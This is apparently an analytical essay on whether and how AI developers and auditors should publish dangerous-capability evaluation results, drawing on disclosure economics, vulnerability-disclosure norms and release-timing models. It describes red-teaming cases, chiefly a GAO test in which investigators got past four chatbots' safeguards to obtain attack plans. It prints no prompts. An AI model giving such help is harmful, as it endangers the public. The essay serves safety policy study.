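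Now suppose the public sees the recommendation but never learns whether it was right. Able officials favour B 30 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent of the time. The public would therefore put the chance that an official is able at only 38 per cent after a recommendation of B, compared with 58 per cent after a recommendation of A. Officials who care about their reputation will all recommend A, whatever their private judgement. The recommendations are then right only 70 per cent of the time, and the public loses its chance to find out who is able. Prat stresses both losses.

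If the public learns only whether the policy succeeded, the problem disappears. An official whose judgement favours B has a 56 per cent chance of success with B and 44 per cent with A, so she recommends B. She does the same if the public sees both the recommendation and the result. Prat found that seeing what experts do is more useful when people can also see the results.

This gives an authority a reason to keep its internal debates private, but not to hide their results. A regulator could decline to publish what each official said about a bank and still publish whether the bank later failed. If it also hides the failure, nobody outside it can tell good judgement from bad, which benefits officials with poor judgement.

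Central banks have used a similar argument to defend closed meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, note that some policymakers accept that a democracy needs some openness but think too much would make their meetings less useful. Until 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, did not realise that the Federal Reserve was keeping transcripts of their meetings. When this came out, the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Researchers can therefore compare how members spoke before and after they learned that outsiders would eventually read their words.

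Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software that identifies the topics people talk about to look for two effects of publishing transcripts. Committee members might prepare more carefully if they expected outsiders to read the transcripts, which the researchers call discipline. They might also become less willing to say anything unusual, which the researchers call conformity. Both effects should be stronger among members with less experience on the committee, because they have more of a reputation to build. Comparing changes in their speech with changes in the speech of longer-serving members helps separate the effects of publication from other changes in the same years.

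Hansen and colleagues found that the way members spoke changed considerably, with evidence of both discipline and conformity. Newer members used more figures when they discussed the state of the economy, as you would expect if they had prepared better. But they took less part in the exchanges about what to do with interest rates. To judge which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much each member's words influenced what others went on to talk about, and the result suggested that discipline outweighed conformity.

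This weakens the claim that openness ruins discussion, at least for this committee. It doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved, because a member can influence a discussion and still be wrong. The transcripts also don't include what members said to one another in private before a meeting. The five-year delay may also have helped, because by the time outsiders read an argument about interest rates, they know what happened to inflation and employment and can judge a dissenting member by whether she turned out to be right.

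## What evaluation results tell attackers and defenders

Unlike the minutes of an interest-rate meeting, a report on a dangerous-capability evaluation might help someone commit a crime, because people planning harm can read it as easily as people trying to prevent it. But some parts of a report help attackers much more than other parts do.

### Five layers of a report

| Layer | What someone planning harm gains | What someone preparing against it gains |
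|---|---|---|
| Whether the model crossed a threshold | News that AI can help | A reason to prepare now, and a check on whether the developer has added the safeguards it promised |
| Scores | A guide to which model is most useful | A measure of how fast the danger is growing |
| Tasks | Material for training another model | A way to judge whether the test measures the right thing |
| Methods used to draw out the capability | A way to get the same help from similar models | A way to repeat the test |
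| Gaps in the safeguards | A way past them, until the developer closes the gap | A list of repairs |

News that a model has crossed a threshold helps an attacker only if it changes the attacker's plans. Suppose an attack is worth 100 to a group that sees a 30 per cent chance that AI could make it work. If the group can find out at a cost of 1, by typing questions into a chatbot, it will try regardless of what evaluators publish. If it needs a programme costing 40, it will start only if it thinks the chance is above 40 per cent. A defender who can prevent a loss of 50 by spending 20 will also act only if the chance is above 40 per cent. A report that raises everyone's estimate to 90 per cent therefore prompts the defender to act in both cases, but it changes the attacker's decision only when the attacker needs the costly programme.

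Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that evaluation results could spur new, expensive weapons programmes. They recalled a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

Shevlane and colleagues also saw hazards in the material behind the results. Questions that measure a dangerous skill can help teach it if someone *fine-tunes* a model on them, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. Techniques for drawing out a capability may work on similar models, and are most worth protecting if they took expertise or long experimentation to find. Evaluators may also train a model to be dangerous so they can study it. Shevlane and colleagues compared the more inventive work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities.

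Defenders still need to know something about methods, because a low score may mean only that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance. An evaluator can show how hard it tried by publishing how many hours it worked, what expertise it had and whether it fine-tuned the model, without publishing its prompts.

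### Reporting only a high threshold

Because competing developers might cut corners if they saw each other's scores, Shevlane and colleagues sketched a policy for what developers could tell one another before deployment. Developers would promptly report important alignment problems, where a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intend. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed a certain threshold, which could be set high, and would share more after deployment.

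A high reporting threshold reveals less but leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 90, and scores rise by 5 points a month. A report at 80 gives two months' notice, while a report at 60 gives six. Shevlane and colleagues offered the policy only as an illustration, and only for reports between developers. They also encouraged developers to report results to regulators and outside researchers, and to demonstrate worrying capabilities to policymakers.

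The paper dates from a time when few outsiders tested models, and practice has since become more open. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings, including that some OpenAI models showed little resistance to requests for dangerous help, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also publishes comparisons between models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites its July 2026 finding that, in cyber tests, the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a capability seen in a closed model becomes freely available. The estimate is rough, because the figures come from one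 evaluator and partly from internal tests.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

Attackers can exploit a gap in a model's safeguards, like a flaw in software, until its maker repairs it. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish later. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analysed how long researchers should wait. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), they found that the best deadline gives the maker enough time to write a patch but not enough to put it off. The industry norm became 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

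Suppose a maker needs 60 days to write a patch at full speed, and takes 200 if nobody sets a deadline. If a deadline allows more than 60 days, the maker uses all of them. A flaw that is public and unpatched does users 10 units of harm a day. A secret flaw does 1 unit a day on average, because an attacker may find it independently. The last column shows what happens if AI makes such discoveries so common that a secret flaw does 8 units a day.

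| When the finder publishes | Total cost if a secret flaw costs 1 a day | Total cost if a secret flaw costs 8 a day |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 600 | 600 |
| After 30 days | 330 | 540 |
| After 60 days | 60 | 480 |
| After 90 days | 90 | 720 |
| Only when the maker has a patch | 200 | 1,600 |

A deadline of 60 days is best in both columns. A shorter one exposes users before the patch is ready, and a longer one lets the maker delay. But when attackers often find flaws themselves, waiting 60 days saves only 120 compared with publishing at once, instead of 540. Waiting 90 days is then worse than publishing at once, and secrecy without a deadline is worst of all. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is pushing software security in this direction. It also helps attackers after a patch comes out, because they can now work back from the patch to the flaw in hours instead of days or weeks. (The example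 leaves out the time users take to install patches.)

The case for a deadline applies more directly to gaps in a model's safeguards, which the developer can close, than to findings about what the model can do. Hospitals, software firms or suppliers of hazardous materials may be the ones who need to respond to those findings, and a confidential report to the developer doesn't reach them.

### Whom secrecy delays

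Withholding something dangerous gives defenders time only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey models this problem for AI releases. If a developer withholds a model, a state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal it, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A small organisation defending its own network often can't do any of these things.

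In this calculation, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model therefore adds q·e^(−λt) to what the group is expected to have by then, where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates for the first two groups, a rate of zero for the third, and q = 1 for all three.

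| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What release adds after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | No substitute | 0% | 1.00 |

Here, withholding the model hurts defenders more than it hurts sophisticated adversaries, but it hurts opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, the most. Unequal delay therefore doesn't settle whether a developer should release a model. Other numbers can also reverse the comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries. If adversaries wait five years on average and defenders eight months, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. Even if adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, they can gain more from release if the model is five times as useful to them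 (0.68 against 0.61).

Commey compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to almost unrestricted downloads, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32 per cent with a wider one. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody has measured how quickly the various groups find substitutes.

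Restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team used GLM 5.2, a model it ran itself. Commey points out that nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the work, and that the case doesn't show that releasing more models would have prevented the attack.

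### A head start for defenders

A developer can give a model to defenders first instead of withholding it from everyone. Landolt and colleagues model this as a race over software flaws. The attacker has to discover a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to discover the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that the attempt succeeds. If that chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average.

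The table applies this formula to the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. It leaves out attackers who reverse-engineer patches.

| Who has which model | Attacker is ready after | Patch ships after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

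Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the patch ships first. In the full model, the developer's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release.

The estimates behind this are weak because they come from GPT-5.1, which played five expert roles and read benchmark results and system cards. They also imply that the attacker's lead is recent. If both sides had the older GPT-4o, the patch would ship after 35 weeks and the attacker would be ready after 39. The length of the best head start also depends on how much delay harms the developer, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume.

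Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws before any public release. This shows that a capable defender can use a head start, though Mozilla has the advantage of writing its own software and being able to update it quickly.

In Commey's model, the success of a head start depends heavily on that speed. A head start works if protection is in place before adversaries have either a substitute or the released model. If defenders take an average of five months to put protection in place and adversaries take just over a year to find a substitute, a one-year head start has a 70 per cent chance of working. If defenders need two years and adversaries only three months, the chance is 11 per cent, and a longer head start would hardly raise it.

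### From releasing models to releasing results

Both papers are about access to a model, so only some of their conclusions apply to reports about a model. Commey's question about who is delayed still applies, but here someone without the report can run the test themselves or read another report. Suppose a skilled group needs a month on average to find a certain way past a model's safeguards, and a novice needs five years. After three months of secrecy, 95 per cent of skilled groups will have found it, but only 5 per cent of novices. Secrecy therefore keeps the method mainly from novices, but also from the developer unless the evaluator shares it privately.

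A head start is useful here too. A developer that hears early about a gap can close it, and a software firm that hears early about a new kind of attack can prepare. But early warning helps little if an organisation has no staff or money to act on it. A published method, like a downloaded model, also can't be taken back.

Commey's comparison of policies doesn't apply to evaluation results, because releasing a result often doesn't give people a capability the way releasing a model does. An attacker who learns only that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold can't use that fact, except perhaps to decide that a similar project is worth funding. If the model is already on sale, withholding the result denies defenders a warning without taking the capability away from attackers.

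Landolt and colleagues found that defenders gain little when both sides get the same model. That finding doesn't apply to evaluation results either, because attackers and defenders use the same report differently. Once a developer has closed a gap, for example, knowing about it no longer helps anyone attack that model, but other developers can still learn from it. The paper also can't show how much secrecy helps, because each side in its setup can see the other's progress, and the defender's protection comes entirely from having a better model than the attacker.

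### Four chatbots and a partly published test

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published some details of a test and withheld others. That spring its investigators had posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards on all four responded, for instance by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours, MeriTalk (2026) reports. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

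GAO's report, dated 16 October and made public on 18 November, gave that finding and outlined the scenarios. It also named the general kinds of technique the investigators used, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which platform had produced which plan. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) explains that GAO was concerned the details could help others repeat the tests.

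Would-be attackers probably learned little from the finding itself. Anyone can easily try a chatbot, and in March the Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) had already described a similar test, an attempt to get past the safeguards of three popular platforms. But Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the report, responded by promising early hearings on AI safety. GAO's Kevin Walsh described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research, but thought staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand", according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026).

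None of an earlier US government study was published. In that study, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards of several AI systems in October 2024. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* attributes the decision not to publish to politics, not to fear of helping attackers. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the makers of those systems may have learned what to fix. Other developers, whose models might have had the same weaknesses, did not get the report.

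GAO's report offers few scores because of the limits of its testing, not because of secrecy. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to the lack of a comparison test without AI. Readers therefore can't tell how much the chatbots added to what an ordinary internet search would have provided, and publishing the prompts would not have changed that.

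Hiding which platform produced which plan makes it harder for attackers to pick the weakest platform and, normally, for customers to pick the safest. Customers lost little here because GAO had not given all the platforms the same scenario.

Withholding the methods had a clearer drawback. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes an October letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI was in a better position and reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported that this model generally refused more often and gave safer answers, but GAO's report did not independently verify this.

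At least five months passed between the tests and publication, longer than the usual deadline for disclosing a software flaw, and all four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. But a developer can use a delay to repair a particular gap only if it knows what the gap is, and Anthropic was still asking for details in October. GAO described a similar problem in 2018, when it listed difficulty sharing information about vulnerabilities among the barriers to securing US weapons against cyberattack. Giving each company a full private record of its own test soon after the test ended would have made the delay more useful without telling the public anything more.

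## Whether AI developers should publish dangerous-capability results

GAO could test only what any customer can use. Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models, or about what a model could do without its safeguards, comes from the developer. The arguments for and against publishing this information rest on separate claims, some much stronger than others.

### The case for publishing

Developers promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, so outsiders who don't know the test results can't tell whether the promise applies. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why watching how the model behaves is not enough. Suppose two models each refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but without safeguards only one could guide a novice through most of a weapons project. Customers see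 the same behaviour from both, but someone who steals the more capable model, or finds a way round its refusals, gets something far more dangerous. Publishing such results is useful even if few people can interpret them, because a handful of specialists can do it for everyone else if they are free to publish their conclusions.

Developers also often set the threshold, run the test and decide whether their own model has crossed it, and a "yes" may cost them money. Publication lets others spot a weak test, but it can't make a developer try hard to find out what the model can do. A developer can stop testing early, get a low score and report it accurately.

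*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats a test result as a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is. In a simple case of the paper's model, tests detect danger at a constant rate r, and the probability that they reveal a crossing is 1 − e^(−rd) for a system d units above the threshold. Suppose a system is equally likely to be below the threshold or one unit above it. If the tests find nothing, the chance that it is above is still 38 per cent with weak tests (r = 0.5), but 5 per cent with strong ones (r = 3). Two developers could both truthfully write "we found no crossing" and give readers very different grounds for confidence. Outside testers are therefore a better remedy for developers grading themselves than publication alone.

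Governments, too, can't respond to dangers they don't know about. A developer could tell them in confidence, but only the governments it chose would find out, and officials may withhold what they learn. The US study that found 139 ways past AI safeguards in 2024 never reached developers who had not taken part. Publication also lets legislators ask what officials knew and what they did about it.

Supporters of publication argue that a headline result gives attackers little because it doesn't include the method. The exception is a group that would need an expensive project to build the same capability, and might start one after learning that an unreleased model has it. But a group that follows AI closely may already expect the result from the progress of public models.

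### The case for withholding

Rivals who learn that they are close behind may cut corners to catch up, at least if a small lead decides the race. But developers already publish many results that rivals can use to judge where they stand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude Mythos Preview model included cyberattack results alongside scores for programming, mathematics and computer use. A developer that advertises its scores on general skills can't easily argue that its dangerous-capability results are what would start a race.

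Publishing results may also attract people who would not otherwise have thought of misusing a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which gives its member companies' preliminary views on biological tests, calls this an attention hazard. The attention can also help sell the model, because calling it "too dangerous to release" implies that it is very capable. But a company can make that claim without publishing any tests, and a full report makes exaggeration harder because it includes what the model failed to do.

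Most people can do nothing about a model's score on a hacking test, which is another argument against publishing it. But a hospital's head of computer security can act on the score, as can an insurer or a software company, and they protect many people who will never read the report. Publishing a frightening score without advice is still a mistake. Böhm's recommendation that vaccine authorities say clearly what people should do applies here too.

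These three arguments assume that the developer has a result to publish. The last argument for withholding is that a duty to publish may leave the developer without one.

### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found, paradoxically, that a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but might not if it is mandatory. To see why, suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its developer earns 100 if customers know it is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous and 60 if nobody knows. Testing is free.

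If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can test in private, publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. As long as customers assume that a silent developer hasn't tested, it earns 100 or 60, an average of 80, which is more than the 60 it would earn without testing. But customers come to take silence as a sign of a bad result, as with the water filters, so a silent developer gets only 20. Developers that don't test would also get 20, so they all test, and customers learn every result.

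Now suppose the law requires developers to publish any result they have. Testing brings the developer either 100 or 20, which averages 60, the same as not testing. A developer that dislikes risk, or that has to pay anything for the test, will not run it. Customers don't think worse of a developer for not testing, because they know it isn't hiding a result.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studied tests that cost money. Suppose the test in the example costs half the developers 10 and the other half 50. If disclosure is voluntary, only the first group tests. A developer that stays silent may then have either skipped the test or had a bad result, and it earns about 47.

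| Rule | Who tests | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish if you like | Half the developers | A quarter of models are safe, and the rest are uncertain |
| Publish any result you have | Nobody | Nothing |
| Test, and publish the result | Everybody | Every result, at an average cost of 30 |

In the first row, another quarter of developers know that their models are dangerous and don't disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either of the first two rules can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure produces more knowledge, but the public learns only of favorable results. In their full model, a duty to publish reduces testing, but some testing continues because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price.

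They also found that the choice between the two rules makes no difference if firms must compensate customers for all harm, even when the firms were careful, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk. This finding is little help with a catastrophe, because the victims may not be customers and the cost may exceed everything the firm owns.

The remedy, shown in the third row of the table, is to require the test as well as the report. In the example, this is worthwhile if knowing the truth about a model is worth at least 30 on average. But regulators may not know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire but not for poisonous smoke.

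A required AI test could also go out of date quickly. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and the company no longer considers the set informative enough. A law that named Cybench would now require a test that could hardly distinguish one leading model from another. A better law would name the danger and give someone the job of keeping the tests up to date.

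For AI, the disincentive probably varies with the danger. In the example, a bad result always lowers the developer's earnings. But a model that is good at finding flaws in software is valuable to security companies, so its developer has a commercial reason to measure that skill and publish a high score. A developer has much less to gain from finding out whether its model can help someone make a virus.

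Developers also have some idea of what a test will show before they run it. Polinsky and Shavell note that customers will then treat a decision not to test as a bad sign, which restores some of the incentive to test. Shavell showed in 1994 that a duty to disclose gives the best outcome if buyers and sellers are equally well informed before the seller investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that this no longer holds if the seller knows more from the start, as an AI developer usually does.

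### What current reports tell outsiders

Publishing scores is of limited use if the developer doesn't explain them. Critics of leading developers' 2025 reports complained that the results mostly didn't support the companies' claims of safety. OpenAI, for example, gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain why these scores fell short of its threshold or what score would have reached it.

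A test score can depend as much on how the developer runs the test as on the model. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then at about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. The second figure may be closer to what a user could achieve, since users can try again and keep the best answer.

Bowen and colleagues examined reports on slightly older models and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Anthropic reported whether a version that seldom refused requests had crossed the company's thresholds, but not how well the finished product's safeguards worked. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence, and DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no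 safety evaluation. Independent evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because companies didn't give them access to other versions.

The two results are worth more together than apart, because each combination calls for a different decision:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Can probably release it in any form |
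| Not dangerous | Complies | Can probably release it, but should improve the safeguards before building a more capable model |
| Dangerous | Refuses | Can sell restricted access, but should not let people download it, and must guard against theft |
| Dangerous | Complies | Should not release it until the safeguards are stronger |

Someone who sees only that a model refuses can't tell the first row from the third. Even the first row is not a guarantee, because testers can miss both abilities and ways past the safeguards.

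Reports should also show how much chance could have affected a score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar sets of questions, we could expect it to score between 74 and 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 isn't clearly better. ISED recommends that almost every evaluation give such a range, and that evaluators declare any ties to the developer.

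Even a careful dangerous-capability test doesn't measure how likely anyone is to be harmed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman, et al., 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on how to estimate risk from test results. A developer can therefore publish all its results, and people can still honestly disagree about whether the model is safe.

### Claude Mythos Preview: results without a general release

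On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. Anthropic had never before published a system card without a general release. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the public learned the results. Anthropic said in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. The decision was therefore voluntary, which matters to anyone relying on that policy.

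The card reported both successes and failures. In a test of reproducing known software flaws, the model scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulation of a computer system that runs industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of an isolated computer with up-to-date software and the right settings. The simulated networks it defeated had weak security and no active defenders.

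The card's Firefox test shows why detail is useful. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 50 kinds of crash and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so Anthropic reran the test without them. The model still did better than earlier models, and across both versions of the test it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one. A success rate alone would not have shown how few flaws the attacks relied on. Mozilla had already fixed the two main flaws, so describing the pattern gave attackers little help.

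Outsiders can check much less of Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not yet greatly accelerate AI research. The company based this mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to explain to others, so readers still have to trust the company. It was also less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

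Anthropic withheld most of what Claude Mythos Preview had found. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) claimed that the model had discovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched at the time, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

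We have to separate the effects of publishing the results from the effects of the model itself. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and planned to offer it to a small group of companies through an existing programme. The system card can't have prompted work that was nearly finished, though it may have affected what OpenAI and others did later.

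The most visible benefits came from using the model rather than from publishing the report. Anthropic gave partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to it to find and fix flaws in important software. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox also depended on using the model, and a secret programme could have produced them too. In August, Anthropic made the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, available through a security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

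The published results served as a warning to defenders without access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) advised them to start with models already on sale. Opus 4.6 was much worse than Mythos at creating attacks, but it had found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked. Defenders could act on this advice at once, though it is hard to know how many did. Six weeks later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic had worried most about Mythos's ability to combine several steps into a complete attack. That gives defenders a reason to fix flaws that look harmless on their own.

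Some governments did not need the public report, because their organisations were among the outside groups that tested the model for Anthropic and had their own findings. Publication mattered more to other governments and to legislators. It is hard to tell whether the report influenced their later actions, because the attack on Hugging Face in July gave them another reason to worry about AI and hacking.

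Attackers learned from the announcement that such a model existed and roughly how good it was, but they got neither the model nor the unpatched flaws. The news may have led some to try harder with other models, though nobody outside those groups would know. The announcement also served as advertising, since Anthropic described the model as its most capable yet and by August was selling the skills of the model's successor to security teams.

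On balance, the case favours publication. People without access got a usable warning, and OpenAI's model, the clearest sign of a race, predated the report. But the case was relatively easy because Anthropic could publish the results while withholding the model. If a model is already on sale when its developer discovers the danger, publishing the same kind of report could lead attackers to it.

### One test result, five ways to disclose it

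Developers can also choose something between full publication and silence. Suppose that in March a developer tests an unreleased model on 60 hacking tasks. It completes 42 of them, or 70 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 58 to 80 per cent. The developer had set its threshold at 50 per cent. Its testers spent 400 hours on the work, invented a new prompting technique and found a way past the model's safeguards. The model will go on sale in June.

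| Design | What the public learns in March | What others learn in March | What the public learns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | The model is above the threshold | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Tiers by audience | The model is above the threshold and scored about 70%, after 400 hours of testing | Trusted experts learn the prompting technique, and those who can repair the safeguards learn the way past them | More, once the gap is closed |
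| Publication after six months | Nothing | Nothing | The full report in September, without any gap that is still open |
| Confidential report | Nothing | The government learns everything | Whatever the government releases |
| Cryptographic commitment | That a report exists | Nothing more | The full report, with proof that nobody has changed it |

A threshold-only report makes a score of 52 per cent look the same as one of 98, and its result depends on who set the threshold. If this developer had chosen 75 per cent, the same model would have been below it. *Test Design*, a study of how sellers certify their products, finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Making the test harder to pass would give buyers better information. For a dangerous capability, a harder test means a lower threshold, set by someone other than the developer.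 Bowen and colleagues consider threshold reports the minimum a company should publish. When security prevents it from publishing more, they want it to give the details to government bodies that can check them.

Tiered disclosure gives each audience the information it can use. The Frontier Model Forum would publish the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations, share detailed methods only with trusted experts, and disclose specific weaknesses only to those responsible for dealing with them. ISED also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies and the developer, but it would publish unless there is a reason not to, such as helping attackers or leaking test questions into training data. The forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that this will do no harm. The two would often agree about an obvious danger, but the forum's rule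 keeps doubtful cases private, which also suits companies that would rather avoid scrutiny.

The forum's trusted networks can include other AI developers. Tiered sharing may therefore keep details from the public but give them to rivals who might speed up in response. A developer worried mainly about the race should consider this when choosing whom to trust.

The forum also allows the amount of detail to depend on the result. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. This is sensible, but a short report then becomes a sign of danger. That does no harm if the developer publishes the risk level anyway. If the developer wants to withhold the risk level too, readers could guess it from the length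 of the report.

The forum suggests that wider sharing of information about a gap in the safeguards could wait until the developer has closed it, or for a fixed period such as 12 months, which is far longer than the usual 90 days for software flaws. Delaying the headline result is harder to justify, because in the example customers and attackers would have the model for three months before defenders heard about the result. The developer should publish the headline result before the model goes on sale, even if the details have to wait.

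A confidential report lets a government prepare without alerting attackers. But as with a bank supervisor's secret findings, the public can't tell whether officials have acted on it.

A *cryptographic commitment* lets a developer prove later what it knew earlier. The developer runs its report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can practically work out the report from the string, and changing a single digit in the report would produce a different string. When the developer later publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic used this method for flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and promised the details once patches were ready. Outsiders will then be able to confirm that Anthropic had recorded those flaws by April.

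If the file contained only the number of tasks completed, an outsider could calculate the string for each of the 61 possible numbers and see which matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this. A dishonest developer could also commit to two reports, one flattering and one not, and later reveal only the one it preferred. Developers should therefore register each test before running it and publish one string per test. Even then, the string proves only that the report has not changed since the string was published. The report could still be false, and the developer could still withhold it.

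The designs work better in combination. In March, the developer in the example could announce that the model had crossed the threshold, and say how hard its testers had tried and what safeguards it would add before June. It could give the full report to the government and explain to its own engineers how to get past the safeguards. It could also publish the string, promise to release the report in September, and give an outside body the right to release it if the developer doesn't. Rivals would still learn that the model was above the threshold, so the race remains the best reason to say less. But that reason is strong only if they didn't already know and a small lead would decide the outcome.

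## Who controls what is published about AI tests

An outside body can release a developer's test results only if it has them and nobody can stop it. In 2026, the US government's AI testers had such results but lost the freedom to publish them.

These testers work in a small Commerce Department unit that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The unit tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. It also used to publish reports on what models could do and how they compared.

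### How the US government went quiet

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test before releasing them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week, without explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who say White House officials ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI.

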